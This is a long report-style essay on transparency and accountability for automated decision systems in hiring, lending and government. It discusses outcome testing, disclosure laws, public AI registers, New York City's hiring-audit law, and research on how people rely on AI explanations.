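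Ananny and Crawford would rather examine how a system behaves together with the staff, data and rules around it than look for the truth inside its code. The Dutch childcare scandal supports their view, since the government ignored the National Ombudsman's highly critical report in 2017. But a minister can ignore a table of error rates just as easily, so outcome testing is also weak without the power to force a change.

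### Whether people meet the same standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, support a right to an explanation but think many proposals set too high a standard for it. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physical make-up, by design, and by beliefs and goals. A judge explains a sentence by her beliefs and goals, and nobody expects her to show what happened in her brain. Yet some proposals for AI would require the equivalent, a view of the model's inner workings.

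The reasons people give for their decisions may not be true either. Zerilli and colleagues note that a judge may settle on a fair outcome and then search for a precedent to justify it, and that loan officers can be swayed by an applicant's grooming. Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people tolerate this because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

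Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the double standard argument in order to reject it. The argument's first premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, nobody should worry that opaque AI needs to be more transparent.

The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. If clerks give unreliable reasons, the institution could owe people better reasons for decisions by clerks and models alike. A faulty model may also affect all of a bank's cases, while a prejudiced clerk handles only some of them. And a tester can run a model again with one fact changed, but a clerk given the same test will remember the first file. More openness is therefore easier to achieve and more useful for a model than for a clerk. Zerilli and colleagues have a stronger case against long technical explanations, which the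 European judges in the Dun & Bradstreet case did not want in a letter either.

### Accuracy without understanding

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the ethicist Alex John London (2019) argues that proven accuracy can justify using a system nobody understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. He thinks that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, reliable evidence that something works can matter more than an explanation of why it works. London adds in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own judgement and undervalue statistical methods, so requiring explanations could keep a worse decision-maker in place.

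The case for testing results is strong for a diagnostic tool but weaker for a loan model. A doctor and a patient usually want the same result, while a bank may prefer refusing ten good borrowers to accepting one bad one. The bank also can't observe all its mistakes. If it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default, it knows that 5% of its approvals were mistakes, but not how many of the 400 people it refused would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to a random sample of the people its model rejects and accept some losses.

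### An outcome test worked through

Suppose an employer uses software to choose whom to interview. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and the software approves 600 from group A and 420 from group B. The approval rates are 60% and 42%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives 0.70. Under an employment guideline that American federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Group B would have needed 480 approvals to reach that ratio.

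The guideline is a rule of thumb, so an employer below 0.80 can still defend its method by showing that the method selects people who can do the job. A low ratio can also arise by chance when there are few applicants. Approving six of ten people from one group and four of ten from the other gives an even lower ratio, 0.67, but a gap at least that large would appear about half the time if everyone had a 50% chance of approval.

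Suppose the software marks people down for a break in employment of more than six months, and more people in group B have taken one to care for relatives. The employer writes to each of the 980 refused applicants and truthfully says that a break counted against them. No single letter reveals the gap of 18 percentage points between the groups, just as no single letter did for the two towns in the earlier benefits example. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, adds that an explanation of one refusal may not reveal the influence of a private supplier either.

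The ratio alone doesn't show whether the software made mistakes. To find out, the employer could ask experienced recruiters to reassess all the applicants without seeing the software's results. The table gives two possible findings for group B, both consistent with 420 approvals.

| | Group A | Group B, if 600 are qualified | Group B, if 420 are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 600 | 600 | 420 |
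| Qualified and approved | 540 | 380 | 378 |
| Unqualified but approved | 60 | 40 | 42 |
| Qualified but refused | 60 | 220 | 42 |
| Share of qualified people refused | 10% | 37% | 10% |

If 600 people in group B are qualified, the software wrongly refuses them almost four times as often as it refuses qualified people in group A. If only 420 are qualified, it treats qualified people in both groups alike, and the gap comes from differences in qualifications, which may have unjust causes that the employer didn't create. Even then, the software would fail the four-fifths test. Someone therefore has to decide which measure matters before the testing starts. Otherwise the employer can report whichever looks better.

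A system can also pass the group test and be badly wrong about one person. Suppose the employer replaces the software, and the new version approves 600 people from group A and 590 from group B, a ratio of 0.98. One refused applicant shares a name with a man whom another company dismissed for theft, and the software has merged their files. No error rate would reveal this one case in 2,000. But if his refusal letter mentions the dismissal, he will spot the mistake at once.

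A test of results can miss a disparity if nobody compares the groups it affects. Suppose groups A and B each contain 500 men and 500 women, and the software approves 350 men and 250 women from group A, and 250 men and 350 women from group B. It has approved 600 people from each group, and 600 men and 600 women, so the ratio of approval rates is 1.0 both between the groups and between the sexes. Yet within group A, the software approves women at only 0.71 times the rate of men.

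New York City requires audits of hiring software that compare groups in this way, and the next section looks at how employers have responded.

### Gaming

Outcome testing is also attractive because it seems to avoid the problems with disclosure. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* examines the usual objections to full transparency: people could game the system, companies could lose their competitive advantage, published datasets could expose private information, and complex models would still be hard to hold to account.

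In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) define gaming as behaviour that makes people look more eligible than they are. They argue that disclosure seriously increases gaming only under four conditions. The system must measure an imperfect stand-in for what the institution wants to know. Applicants must be able to change what the system measures. The change must be worth the effort or expense, and it must not make them any more suitable.

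If the employer's software counts phrases from the job advertisement that appear in a CV, all four conditions hold, since anyone can paste those phrases in. The employer then has a good reason to hide the rule from applicants, though not from an auditor. If the software rewards a certificate in a program the job requires, applicants who respond by taking the course become better candidates. Applicants cannot undo a past break in employment, and if they lie about their dates, the employer can check with previous employers. Applicants also cannot change which data the developers used or what the developers trained the model to predict.

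Institutions sometimes claim a risk of gaming when these conditions don't hold. New York City's school officials have cited this risk, along with trade secrecy, to justify not telling parents how the admissions lottery works. A child's result depends partly on a random number. Parents can't change that number, but knowing it might help them choose more sensibly which schools to list.

There is little evidence of how often gaming happens. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber drivers, who formed coalitions through online communities to exploit the company's system. Uber found some of the loopholes and kept changing its software to close them. This shows that gaming happens, but the drivers organised it among themselves, so it isn't clear that more secrecy would have stopped them. Cofone and Strandburg also cite two studies that find that making a model public can improve its predictions.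 This could happen if suitable people find it easier than unsuitable people to do what the model rewards.

### Trade secrets, privacy and security

The law protects trade secrets partly so that companies can recover the cost of developing something new. It normally lets competitors invent the same thing independently or take a product apart to see how it works, which limits how long the secret lasts. Cofone and Strandburg point out that these limits barely apply to decision systems. A competitor can't buy a bank's scoring model and examine it, and the model's results are scattered among thousands of applicants. Often only the bank has the data needed to build a rival model. The secret may therefore last far longer than the investment justifies.

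When a government orders a custom system, the contract price covers development, so the developer doesn't need secrecy to recover its costs. A company that sells one product to many clients could show the details only to a regulator or court, as European judges have allowed, or release them after a delay.

Outcome testing also raises privacy problems, because a tester has to know who belongs to which group. An employer may never have asked about applicants' religion or ethnic origin, and applicants may not want it to know. Results for small groups can also identify people. If a report shows that two applicants belonged to a minority and the employer interviewed neither, their acquaintances may guess who they were. An independent tester could hold the group data separately from the employer and publish results only for larger groups. Outcome testing is clearly more secure than disclosing source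 code, because an attacker might find a flaw in the code but can learn almost nothing about the software from an approval rate.

### Why disclosure rules fail

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies in laws that make developers disclose information about their training data. Several of the problems also apply to requirements to explain individual decisions, though that isn't the paper's subject.

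Shen and colleagues find a gap between what lawmakers want from transparency rules and what the rules require. California's AB 2013, for example, makes developers of generative AI state whether their data include personal information. A woman who wants to know whether her own data are included would need to search the dataset, and no current policy they examined lets her do that. They also note that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because developers' other choices during training also affect bias. A regulator who cares about bias therefore learns more from testing the model than from reading about its data.

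The second gap is between the duty to disclose and its enforcement. Advocates often compare AI disclosures to nutrition labels, but American regulators have done little to check that those labels are accurate. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and it later stopped sampling. It won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the state law that would probably apply caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. Breaking the law may be cheaper than obeying it, because a full disclosure could expose a developer to a much larger copyright claim.

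Disclosure doesn't always lead to useful change. After a new American rule required sesame to be labelled as an allergen, some producers began adding it to their food because this was safer for them than failing to declare a trace of it. Borrowers taking out federal home loans can face 50 disclosure forms, too many for most people to absorb. Consumers also need an alternative, but someone who dislikes how a benefits office uses AI can't apply to another one.

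These failures are a good reason to require fewer disclosures and to check them properly. They favour outcome testing over explanations less than they first seem to, because an employer's published approval rates are also a disclosure, like a food label. If nobody checks the vitamin content listed on food, an employer has little reason to expect that anyone will check its figures.

### Who benefits from secrecy

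Cofone and Strandburg argue that leaving institutions to decide what to disclose would be worse. They describe the relationship between institutions and the public as a principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts for a principal but has different interests and knows more. A benefits office acts for the public by law. They extend this to banks, employers and landlords, because laws against discrimination give these institutions duties to the public too. Whether a private company acts for the public is debatable, since its managers also answer to its owners, but the incentives Cofone and Strandburg describe exist either way.

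An institution pays for better decisions, while much of the harm from bad ones falls on other people. It can save money by tolerating errors nobody will notice, or concentrate on preventing those that would embarrass it. A court official may face public anger if a defendant they released reoffends, but few people will hear about a defendant the court detained unnecessarily. Openness would reveal which errors the institution chose to tolerate, which gives it a reason for secrecy besides the ones it will naturally mention, such as trade secrets or the risk of people gaming the system.

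Automation doesn't remove these incentives. Amazon built a tool to screen CVs using records of its own hiring, which had favoured men, and the tool disadvantaged women. The biased choices had moved from individual recruiters to the people who designed the system. Amazon discovered the problem by testing the tool. Results can reveal what designers miss, but someone has to look at them and be willing to act.

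Cofone and Strandburg would make institutions routinely disclose their error profiles, which show how often a system wrongly refuses people and how often it wrongly approves them, broken down by group. An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. If a system is right 97% of the time for one group and 65% for another, and the second group makes up about 22% of the applicants, the system is still right about 90% of the time overall.

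The balance between the two kinds of error also matters. Denying food aid to a family that needs it almost certainly does more harm than giving it to one that doesn't, so a food-aid system should make more mistakes of the second kind. If its error profile shows the opposite, the agency may be protecting its budget at the expense of hungry families. Large differences between groups, or an unexplained imbalance between the two kinds of error, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the institution would have to justify itself. If a system is wrong very often in both directions, claims that disclosure would enable gaming or reveal trade secrets should carry little weight, since the system is unlikely to contain an innovation worth protecting.

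Outcome testing is better used to decide when to demand explanations, records or code than to replace them. It is less reliable if the institution calculates its own error profile, because the institution has the same motives to make itself look good there as in a refusal letter. For example, it could count a refusal as correct because no one appealed. An outside tester who reviewed a random sample of decision records would be harder to fool.

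The proposal also does less for people whom an accurate system misjudges. Cofone and Strandburg see no major accountability reason to disclose how a system works if it has low error rates in every group. But such a system still makes some mistakes, and the people affected need enough information to correct their own files.

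## Whether institutions disclose what they are required to

Outside testers can sample decisions only from systems that an institution has disclosed. Most governments don't require even their own departments to disclose the systems they use, and where disclosure is required, many institutions ignore the requirement or provide very little information.

### How many governments require disclosure

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed 36 of its members about their use of AI in government in 2023 and 2024. All but one used it somewhere, but only 11 had a formal standard for algorithmic transparency and six had an open register, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) notes that three reported a mandatory repository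 of AI uses and another ten had one to which agencies could contribute voluntarily. Some of these repositories may be internal, so the number of surveyed countries that require agencies to list their AI uses publicly could be lower than three. However, Germany and the United States did not take part in the survey, and the US inventories are both mandatory and public.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) gives a wider count, covering 135 countries up to September 2025. Only 18%, or about 24 countries, required disclosure of government systems, the lowest result on any of the index's indicators. By comparison, 58% had some framework on AI transparency in general, but in 60% of those cases the researchers saw no evidence of implementation.

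The 18% figure is also fairly generous. Adams and colleagues credit the Netherlands with a binding duty because of its Open Government Act, although the country's algorithm register is voluntary. They also praise a Colombian directive that requires public bodies to disclose each system's purpose, data and developer. It dates from 30 September 2025, the last day the index covers, so no agency had had time to comply.

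### What registers omit and what agencies leave blank

Das and Guha searched for national and international registers in June and July 2026 and collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries. They left out registers run by a single city or agency. Because each register has its own form, they matched the forms to 23 common fields, such as a system's name, data and supplier. They then separated fields that are missing from a register's form from fields that are on the form but that agencies leave blank. A government can add missing fields by changing the form, but it has to get its agencies to fill in the blank ones.

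Every register gives a system's name and the organisation responsible, and most describe the system and its stage of development. Few have fields for information that would help a person contest a decision. According to Das and Guha, only the American inventory has a field for appeals, and only the American and Dutch ones have a field for risks. Only two registers have a field for a system's legal basis, and only two have one for external evaluation. The count seems to understate what the British register covers, since its template includes both appeals and risks. The researchers may have worked from a shorter version of the British records.

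The American inventory has 21 of the 23 fields, more than any other, but agencies complete only 54.9% of them on average. Argentina's records are 100% complete but have only five fields. An average American record therefore has about 11 or 12 completed fields, more than twice as many as an Argentine one. A government can raise its completion rate by requiring fewer fields, so the rate means little without the number of fields.

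Completed fields also don't show whether a register includes every system. One way to check is to compare the register with another list for the same country. Das and Guha used Public Sector Tech Watch, which collects examples from across Europe.

| Country | Records in national register | Records in Tech Watch | Records in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 |
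| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 |

In Norway, 48 of the 65 Tech Watch records, or 74%, also appear in the national register. If Tech Watch were a fair sample of Norwegian systems, the 179 systems in the register would be about 74% of the total, and Norway would have about 242 (179 ÷ 0.74). Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

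The same calculation gives about 3,000 systems for Britain and 28,000 for the Netherlands. The Dutch result is hard to believe, and probably means that the two lists count different things. The Dutch register covers algorithms in general, while Das and Guha included only the Tech Watch systems that are based mainly on AI. They may also have missed matches because the lists name or describe a system differently. A journalist who searches only the national register will miss systems that are already public elsewhere, but the small overlaps don't prove that agencies are hiding thousands of systems.

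### Gaps in the Canadian and Australian disclosures

Canada's register covers 42 federal organisations out of more than 200. Some of the others may use no AI, but a reader can't tell which. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) codes all 409 entries for how they describe the system's data, the administrative work around it and the judgement left to staff.

Almost a quarter of the entries (24.4%) don't specify what data the system uses. Others give the source only as "internal documents" or as files from SharePoint, a document-sharing program. Entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Many describe tasks in which errors are inevitable, such as classifying documents, without mentioning errors.

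Some of these gaps matter little to the public because 86% of the systems are for internal use. They matter more for a tool like the border agency's search software, which flags travellers as high-risk and draws on 28 banks of personal data. Das and colleagues did not measure how often independent readers would code an entry the same way, so their counts are firmer evidence than their judgements about how entries understate uncertainty.

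Australia's duty is easier to check because it applies to almost every central government body, including those that use no AI. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 173 bodies' websites in November 2025, nine months after the duty took effect. The researchers found statements from 101 bodies and none from the other 72 (42%). They counted only documents titled "AI transparency statement" or something close to it, so they may have missed a few.

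The researchers then sorted all 2,923 sentences in the 101 statements by subject. Every statement mentioned compliance with regulations and 92% mentioned monitoring, but only 74% discussed effects on the public. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, promises that a human makes the final decision. Like most agencies that make this promise, it gives little detail on how staff review the system's output or how often they intervene. The statements are short, with a median of 498 words, but typically require university-level reading skills.

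### Hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred private employers from using automated software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each race and sex, using the ratio from the earlier example of groups A and B.

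An employer whose software gets a low ratio has no further duty under this law, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, although it could still face an ordinary discrimination claim. The city's rules don't settle whether the auditor should test the software alone or the whole hiring process, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). If recruiters reject many of the women the software recommends, an audit of the software alone won't detect this.

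Employers published few audits or notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 of them and notices to candidates from 13.

These numbers suggest that most employers ignored the law, but they don't prove it, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Under the city's rules, software meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If recruiters treat the output as one of several equal factors, the employer can conclude that it is exempt and publish nothing.

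The 373 employers without a published audit could include companies that use no such software, companies that use it but consider themselves exempt, and companies that are breaking the law. A job applicant can't tell which is which from their websites. The 18 published audits would mean 45% compliance if the law applied to 40 of the 391 employers, but only 9% if it applied to 200. Nobody outside the companies knows how many employers the law covers, which is why Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance".

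This freedom can also skew which audits are published. An employer that gets a bad result can give the score less weight, declare itself exempt and not publish the audit. Nearly all the audits in the study reported ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the software was fair or that employers published only the good results.

The city could solve much of this by requiring every employer above a certain size to state whether it uses hiring software and, if it considers itself exempt, to explain why. Anyone could then recognise a missing statement as a violation. Similarly, the EU already requires providers to register certain systems even if they decide those systems aren't high-risk.

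### Enforcement of the New York law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, with penalties that start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. He judged it "ineffective", partly because the department handled complaints badly and reviewed employers' compliance inaccurately, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a compliance website, reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, while the department had found one.

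The department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to a summary of the audit that the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants were often unaware that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. A department that relies on complaints will therefore hear less about employers that do not disclose their use of AI than about those that do.

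The department has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In January 2026, DLA Piper warned employers that they might face a stricter approach. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. None of this yet shows that the department is catching more violations.

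### What vendors tell governments

Governments buy most of their AI systems from private companies, so an official may be unable to complete a register entry until the supplier answers some questions. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American public bodies, wrote a form with 23 open-ended questions for this purpose. No law requires suppliers to complete it, but in practice they must if they want to join the coalition or sell to its members.

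In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored the forms from 1 to 3 on several subjects. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, where 16 forms got the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. One vendor disclosed only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

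Twenty-one of the forms gave no performance results. Most of these named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Other vendors gave numbers, such as 90% accuracy in internal tests, but readers could not check them because none of the vendors had used a public dataset.

The interviews help explain these answers. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable list, so vendors see them partly as advertising. They also fear that competitors will read the forms, and one vendor called its methods "our edge". Many vendors build their products on another company's language model and can't find out what data that company used. Public officials wanted different things from the form. One worried about bias in training data, while another didn't care how a product worked as long as it solved the problem.

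The 39 forms come from vendors involved with one coalition, so other suppliers may answer differently. But companies that join a transparency scheme are probably more open than average, which makes the results more worrying. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form to start a conversation and relying on independent audits and trials to judge quality. One official recalled a vendor that answered as well as it could because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it. A form with a public part and a confidential part for the buyer might therefore produce better answers than an entirely public one.

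### Four causes of missing information

Some information is missing because the disclosure requirement is too narrow to cover it. The best evidence comes from Australia, where agencies leave software that applies fixed rules out of their statements. The tax office, for example, says it does not consider such software to be AI. Pan and colleagues point out that this also excludes rules a computer learned from data. Suppose an agency trains a model on old fraud cases, finds that people who moved house three times were often suspects, and turns this into a fixed rule for selecting claims. The agency could leave the rule out of its statement, even though the rule carries over any bias in the old cases. Stronger enforcement wouldn't help, because the agency would be complying.

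Vague definitions also prevent readers from telling whether an institution is complying. Only 41 of the 101 Australian statements define AI. If one agency reports two systems and another reports ten, the second may have used a broader definition. New York provides stronger evidence, because an employer's own interpretation there determines whether it publishes anything.

The evidence that institutions stay silent because they face no penalty is more mixed. New York's law has penalties, but employers had little reason to fear them when the department missed so many possible violations. In Australia, 72 bodies had no statement even though the duty clearly applied to them, so neither a narrow rule nor a vague definition explains their silence. Weak enforcement is a plausible explanation, but some small bodies may not have known about the duty or may have had no one to write the statement.

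Institutions also can't disclose AI systems they don't know they have. In 2025 DiNapoli found that New York State had no inventory of the AI its agencies used, according to a press release reposted by Public Personnel Law (2025). According to City & State (2026), a later state report criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own tools. The city replied that its annual list, published in March, had included a record number of tools. This could mean that agencies reported more thoroughly or that they were using more AI.

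Agencies often lack knowledge of their own systems too. Brauneis and Goodman, whose work Kuehnert and colleagues cite, requested records from 42 American agencies and found that the agencies lacked basic facts, such as the training data or the inputs. A fine would not give officials this information after the contract is signed, but a rule against buying a system without it might, at least if the supplier has it. If the supplier depends on another company's language model, the rule would have to cover that company as well.

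### Whether binding rules help

Britain is the most encouraging example. Under its mandatory transparency standard, the register grew from 59 records in May 2025 to the 133 that Das and Guha counted in mid-2026. Departments were probably also using more AI by then, so the mandate may not explain all of the growth.

The American inventory, which Congress requires by law, has 3,611 records, the most in the comparison. But it has the lowest completion rate, so the law seems to have been better at getting agencies to list their systems than to describe them.

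The voluntary Dutch register complicates the case for binding rules. It has 1,507 records, and agencies complete about 84% of the fields it shares with the other registers. The childcare benefits scandal and the ministries' public promise to take part may have put more pressure on Dutch agencies than a weakly enforced law would have. Few other countries have had a government resign over such a scandal, so they probably can't count on a voluntary register working as well.

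## Whether people and reviewers can use what is disclosed

A complete register entry or a truthful refusal letter helps only if somebody reads it, understands it and can act on it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) uses an older distinction between nominal transparency, where an institution releases information, and effective transparency, where the recipients can use it. Surveys and experiments suggest that much disclosure remains nominal, though the reasons differ for applicants, officials and the public.

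### What people know and want

In April 2025, researchers surveyed 1,480 Dutch residents for the country's data protection authority, which published the results a year later. According to PPC Land, 37% did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. The researchers also listed an invented right, "not to be treated by a computer", and 37% believed it was real. Some respondents evidently accepted rights that sounded plausible, so the 63% who recognised the real right probably include some who guessed. If people who have never heard of a right still say they have it 37% of the time, only about 41% of respondents knew about the real one (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.37 ≈ 0.63).

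Only 15% of invitees completed the survey, and all of them had joined a citizens' panel, so they may be better informed than the average resident.

People also often fail to suspect that software was involved. When the researchers described someone who sees advertisements for party supplies after shopping for them, 87% thought an algorithm was probably responsible. Only 39% thought so about repeated rejections by large employers, and 36% about a man who waits years for social housing without an invitation to a viewing. The housing case was that of a real man, Jason, who asked for his data and discovered that software had excluded him because it miscalculated his income.

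The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, surveyed 1,504 adults in March 2026 for its *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2026* (2026). Respondents chose which conditions they considered essential before an organisation uses AI for a decision that might affect them. A large majority (81%) chose a right to human review, 79% chose being told about the AI, 72% chose being able to challenge the decision, and 63% chose a clear explanation, the lowest share for any of the eleven conditions. Respondents could choose as many as they liked, so the figures show which protections people approve of, not which ones they would take the time to use.

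The answers also depend on how an institution describes its system. Only 25% of respondents found AI acceptable for decisions such as loans and benefits, but 64% accepted it for detecting fraud. The Dutch childcare model could have been described as doing either.

### Australia's new duty

The Australian duty that starts in December 2026 relies on privacy policies, but 69% of Australians told the regulator, the OAIC, that they always or often accept a privacy policy without reading most of it. The OAIC's consultation paper, *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), acknowledges that the duty gives people no right to be notified, to request information or to contest a decision. By contrast, Western Australia's own rules, in force since July 2026, require the organisations they cover to notify people, explain on request how they use automated systems, and let people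 ask for human intervention.

The Insurance Council of Australia (2026) told the regulator that excessively detailed documents overload consumers without improving their understanding. Insurers have an interest in shorter disclosures, but the objection is reasonable for a document that most people skip. It is weaker for a sentence in a refusal letter, which the reader has a reason to care about. In its final guidance, the regulator asks for plain language and a structure that lets people request more information and challenge the decision, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026). Organisations should follow the guidance, though it can't create the rights that the law left out.

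### How often people act

Few people use even the rights they have. In the Australian survey, 45% knew that they could ask an organisation for their personal data, and 11% had ever done so. The share who had made a request was higher among those aged 18 to 24, at 27%.

In the Dutch survey, 19% of respondents said an organisation had at some point made an adverse decision about them without being able to explain it. These decisions included job rejections, blocked accounts and refused loans, though the question did not ask whether software had made them. Of these people, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% contacted the regulator and 39% did not complain at all. Of those who did not complain, 31% did not know they could and 27% did not know where or how.

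Clear instructions in the decision letter could remove those two obstacles. If nobody gave both reasons, the two together would account for 58% of the silent group, or about 23 of every 100 people with an unexplained decision. Better instructions could add at most that many, and some of these people would still decide it wasn't worth the trouble.

Others doubt that complaining works. Among Australians who had a privacy concern but did not raise it, 56% thought it would make no difference and 51% thought it would be too hard or take too long. They may be right, since only 9% of those who did complain said the organisation had resolved the issue to their satisfaction. These were complaints about privacy in general, so the rate for automated decisions could be quite different.

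There are better figures on appeals in American health insurance. Private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme, which mainly covers older people, often require approval before a treatment. KFF, a health policy organisation, calculated that patients or their doctors appealed against about 12% of refusals in 2023, and that insurers reversed their decision in more than 80% of those appeals. The data don't separate refusals made by software from those made by employees.

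Out of 100 refusals, about 12 led to an appeal and 10 were reversed. Nobody knows how many of the other 88 were wrong. The proportion is probably well below the roughly 80% of appeals that succeeded, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But if only a quarter were wrong, 22 more patients would have won if they had appealed.

### Explanations and over-reliance

Officials who have to read a system's output may accept it when it is wrong, which researchers call over-reliance, or reject it when it is right, which they call under-reliance. An explanation can reduce one of these errors and increase the other.

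Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The table compares three invented situations.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Explanation that exposes mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations the clerk catches | 40 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Right recommendations the clerk overturns | 50 of 900 | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 110 | 95 | 60 |

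The system alone makes 100 mistakes, and a clerk who sees no explanation raises the total slightly. The persuasive explanation reduces it to 95, mostly because the clerk overrides the system less often. A bank that measured only accuracy would call this a success. But the clerk now lets through 75 of the system's mistakes instead of 60, so an applicant whom the system has misjudged is less likely to have the mistake corrected.

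Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in 2021 in which about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Only some of them could see how the model worked. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not make better use of them. When the model was badly wrong about an apartment, those who could see its workings were less likely to notice and correct the error. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite this study as evidence that designs that seem easy to interpret may not improve decisions.

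Gagan Bansal and colleagues reached a similar result in the same year. Their participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from an American law school entrance test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations did not help further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

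In a pooled analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. That shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and the 41st percentile. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference.

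Explanations can help when they make checking easier. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with an AI system that sometimes gave wrong answers. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and using the explanation to check the answer took less effort than solving the maze. A bank could apply this by showing the clerk the credit file's record of a missed payment next to the applicant's letter disputing it. A chart of feature attributions would take the clerk longer to read and not show the dispute.

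Officials may also trust a system selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In one, participants were more inclined to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about a group. This pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, possibly because the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness could fade as people forget the scandal.

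### The Dutch guidance for reviewers

The Dutch data protection authority published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) lists five factors for organisations to examine: people, technology, design, process and governance. A problem with any of these could prevent the clerk who spent 40 seconds on the refused loan from intervening meaningfully.

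- People: the clerk may not know what the score leaves out.
- Technology: the system may be unable to show which data it used.
- Design: the screen may display a red flag before the clerk has seen the payslips.
- Process: the daily quota may leave no time to open them.
- Governance: managers may question every override and never question an acceptance.

A better explanation would help mainly with the technology and perhaps the design. It would not help with the quota or the managers, so a bank that only bought explanation software would probably be disappointed.

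Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarises responses to the regulator's consultation. Some respondents argued that meaningful intervention is impossible when nobody can explain the system's data and algorithms intelligibly, and the summary gives machine learning as an example. They are right about mistakes inside the model, such as a hidden penalty for a postcode, because a clerk has nothing to compare the score with. But a clerk who finds a letter about a disputed phone bill can correct the decision without knowing how the model weighs missed payments. Other respondents pointed out that human judgement also allows exceptions to a rule, which requires understanding the applicant's circumstances more than the model.

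### Whether disclosure should raise trust

In many experiments, disclosing AI use lowered trust, although institutions often promote transparency as a way to build it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) reported 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, for example a professor who used it for grading. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use.

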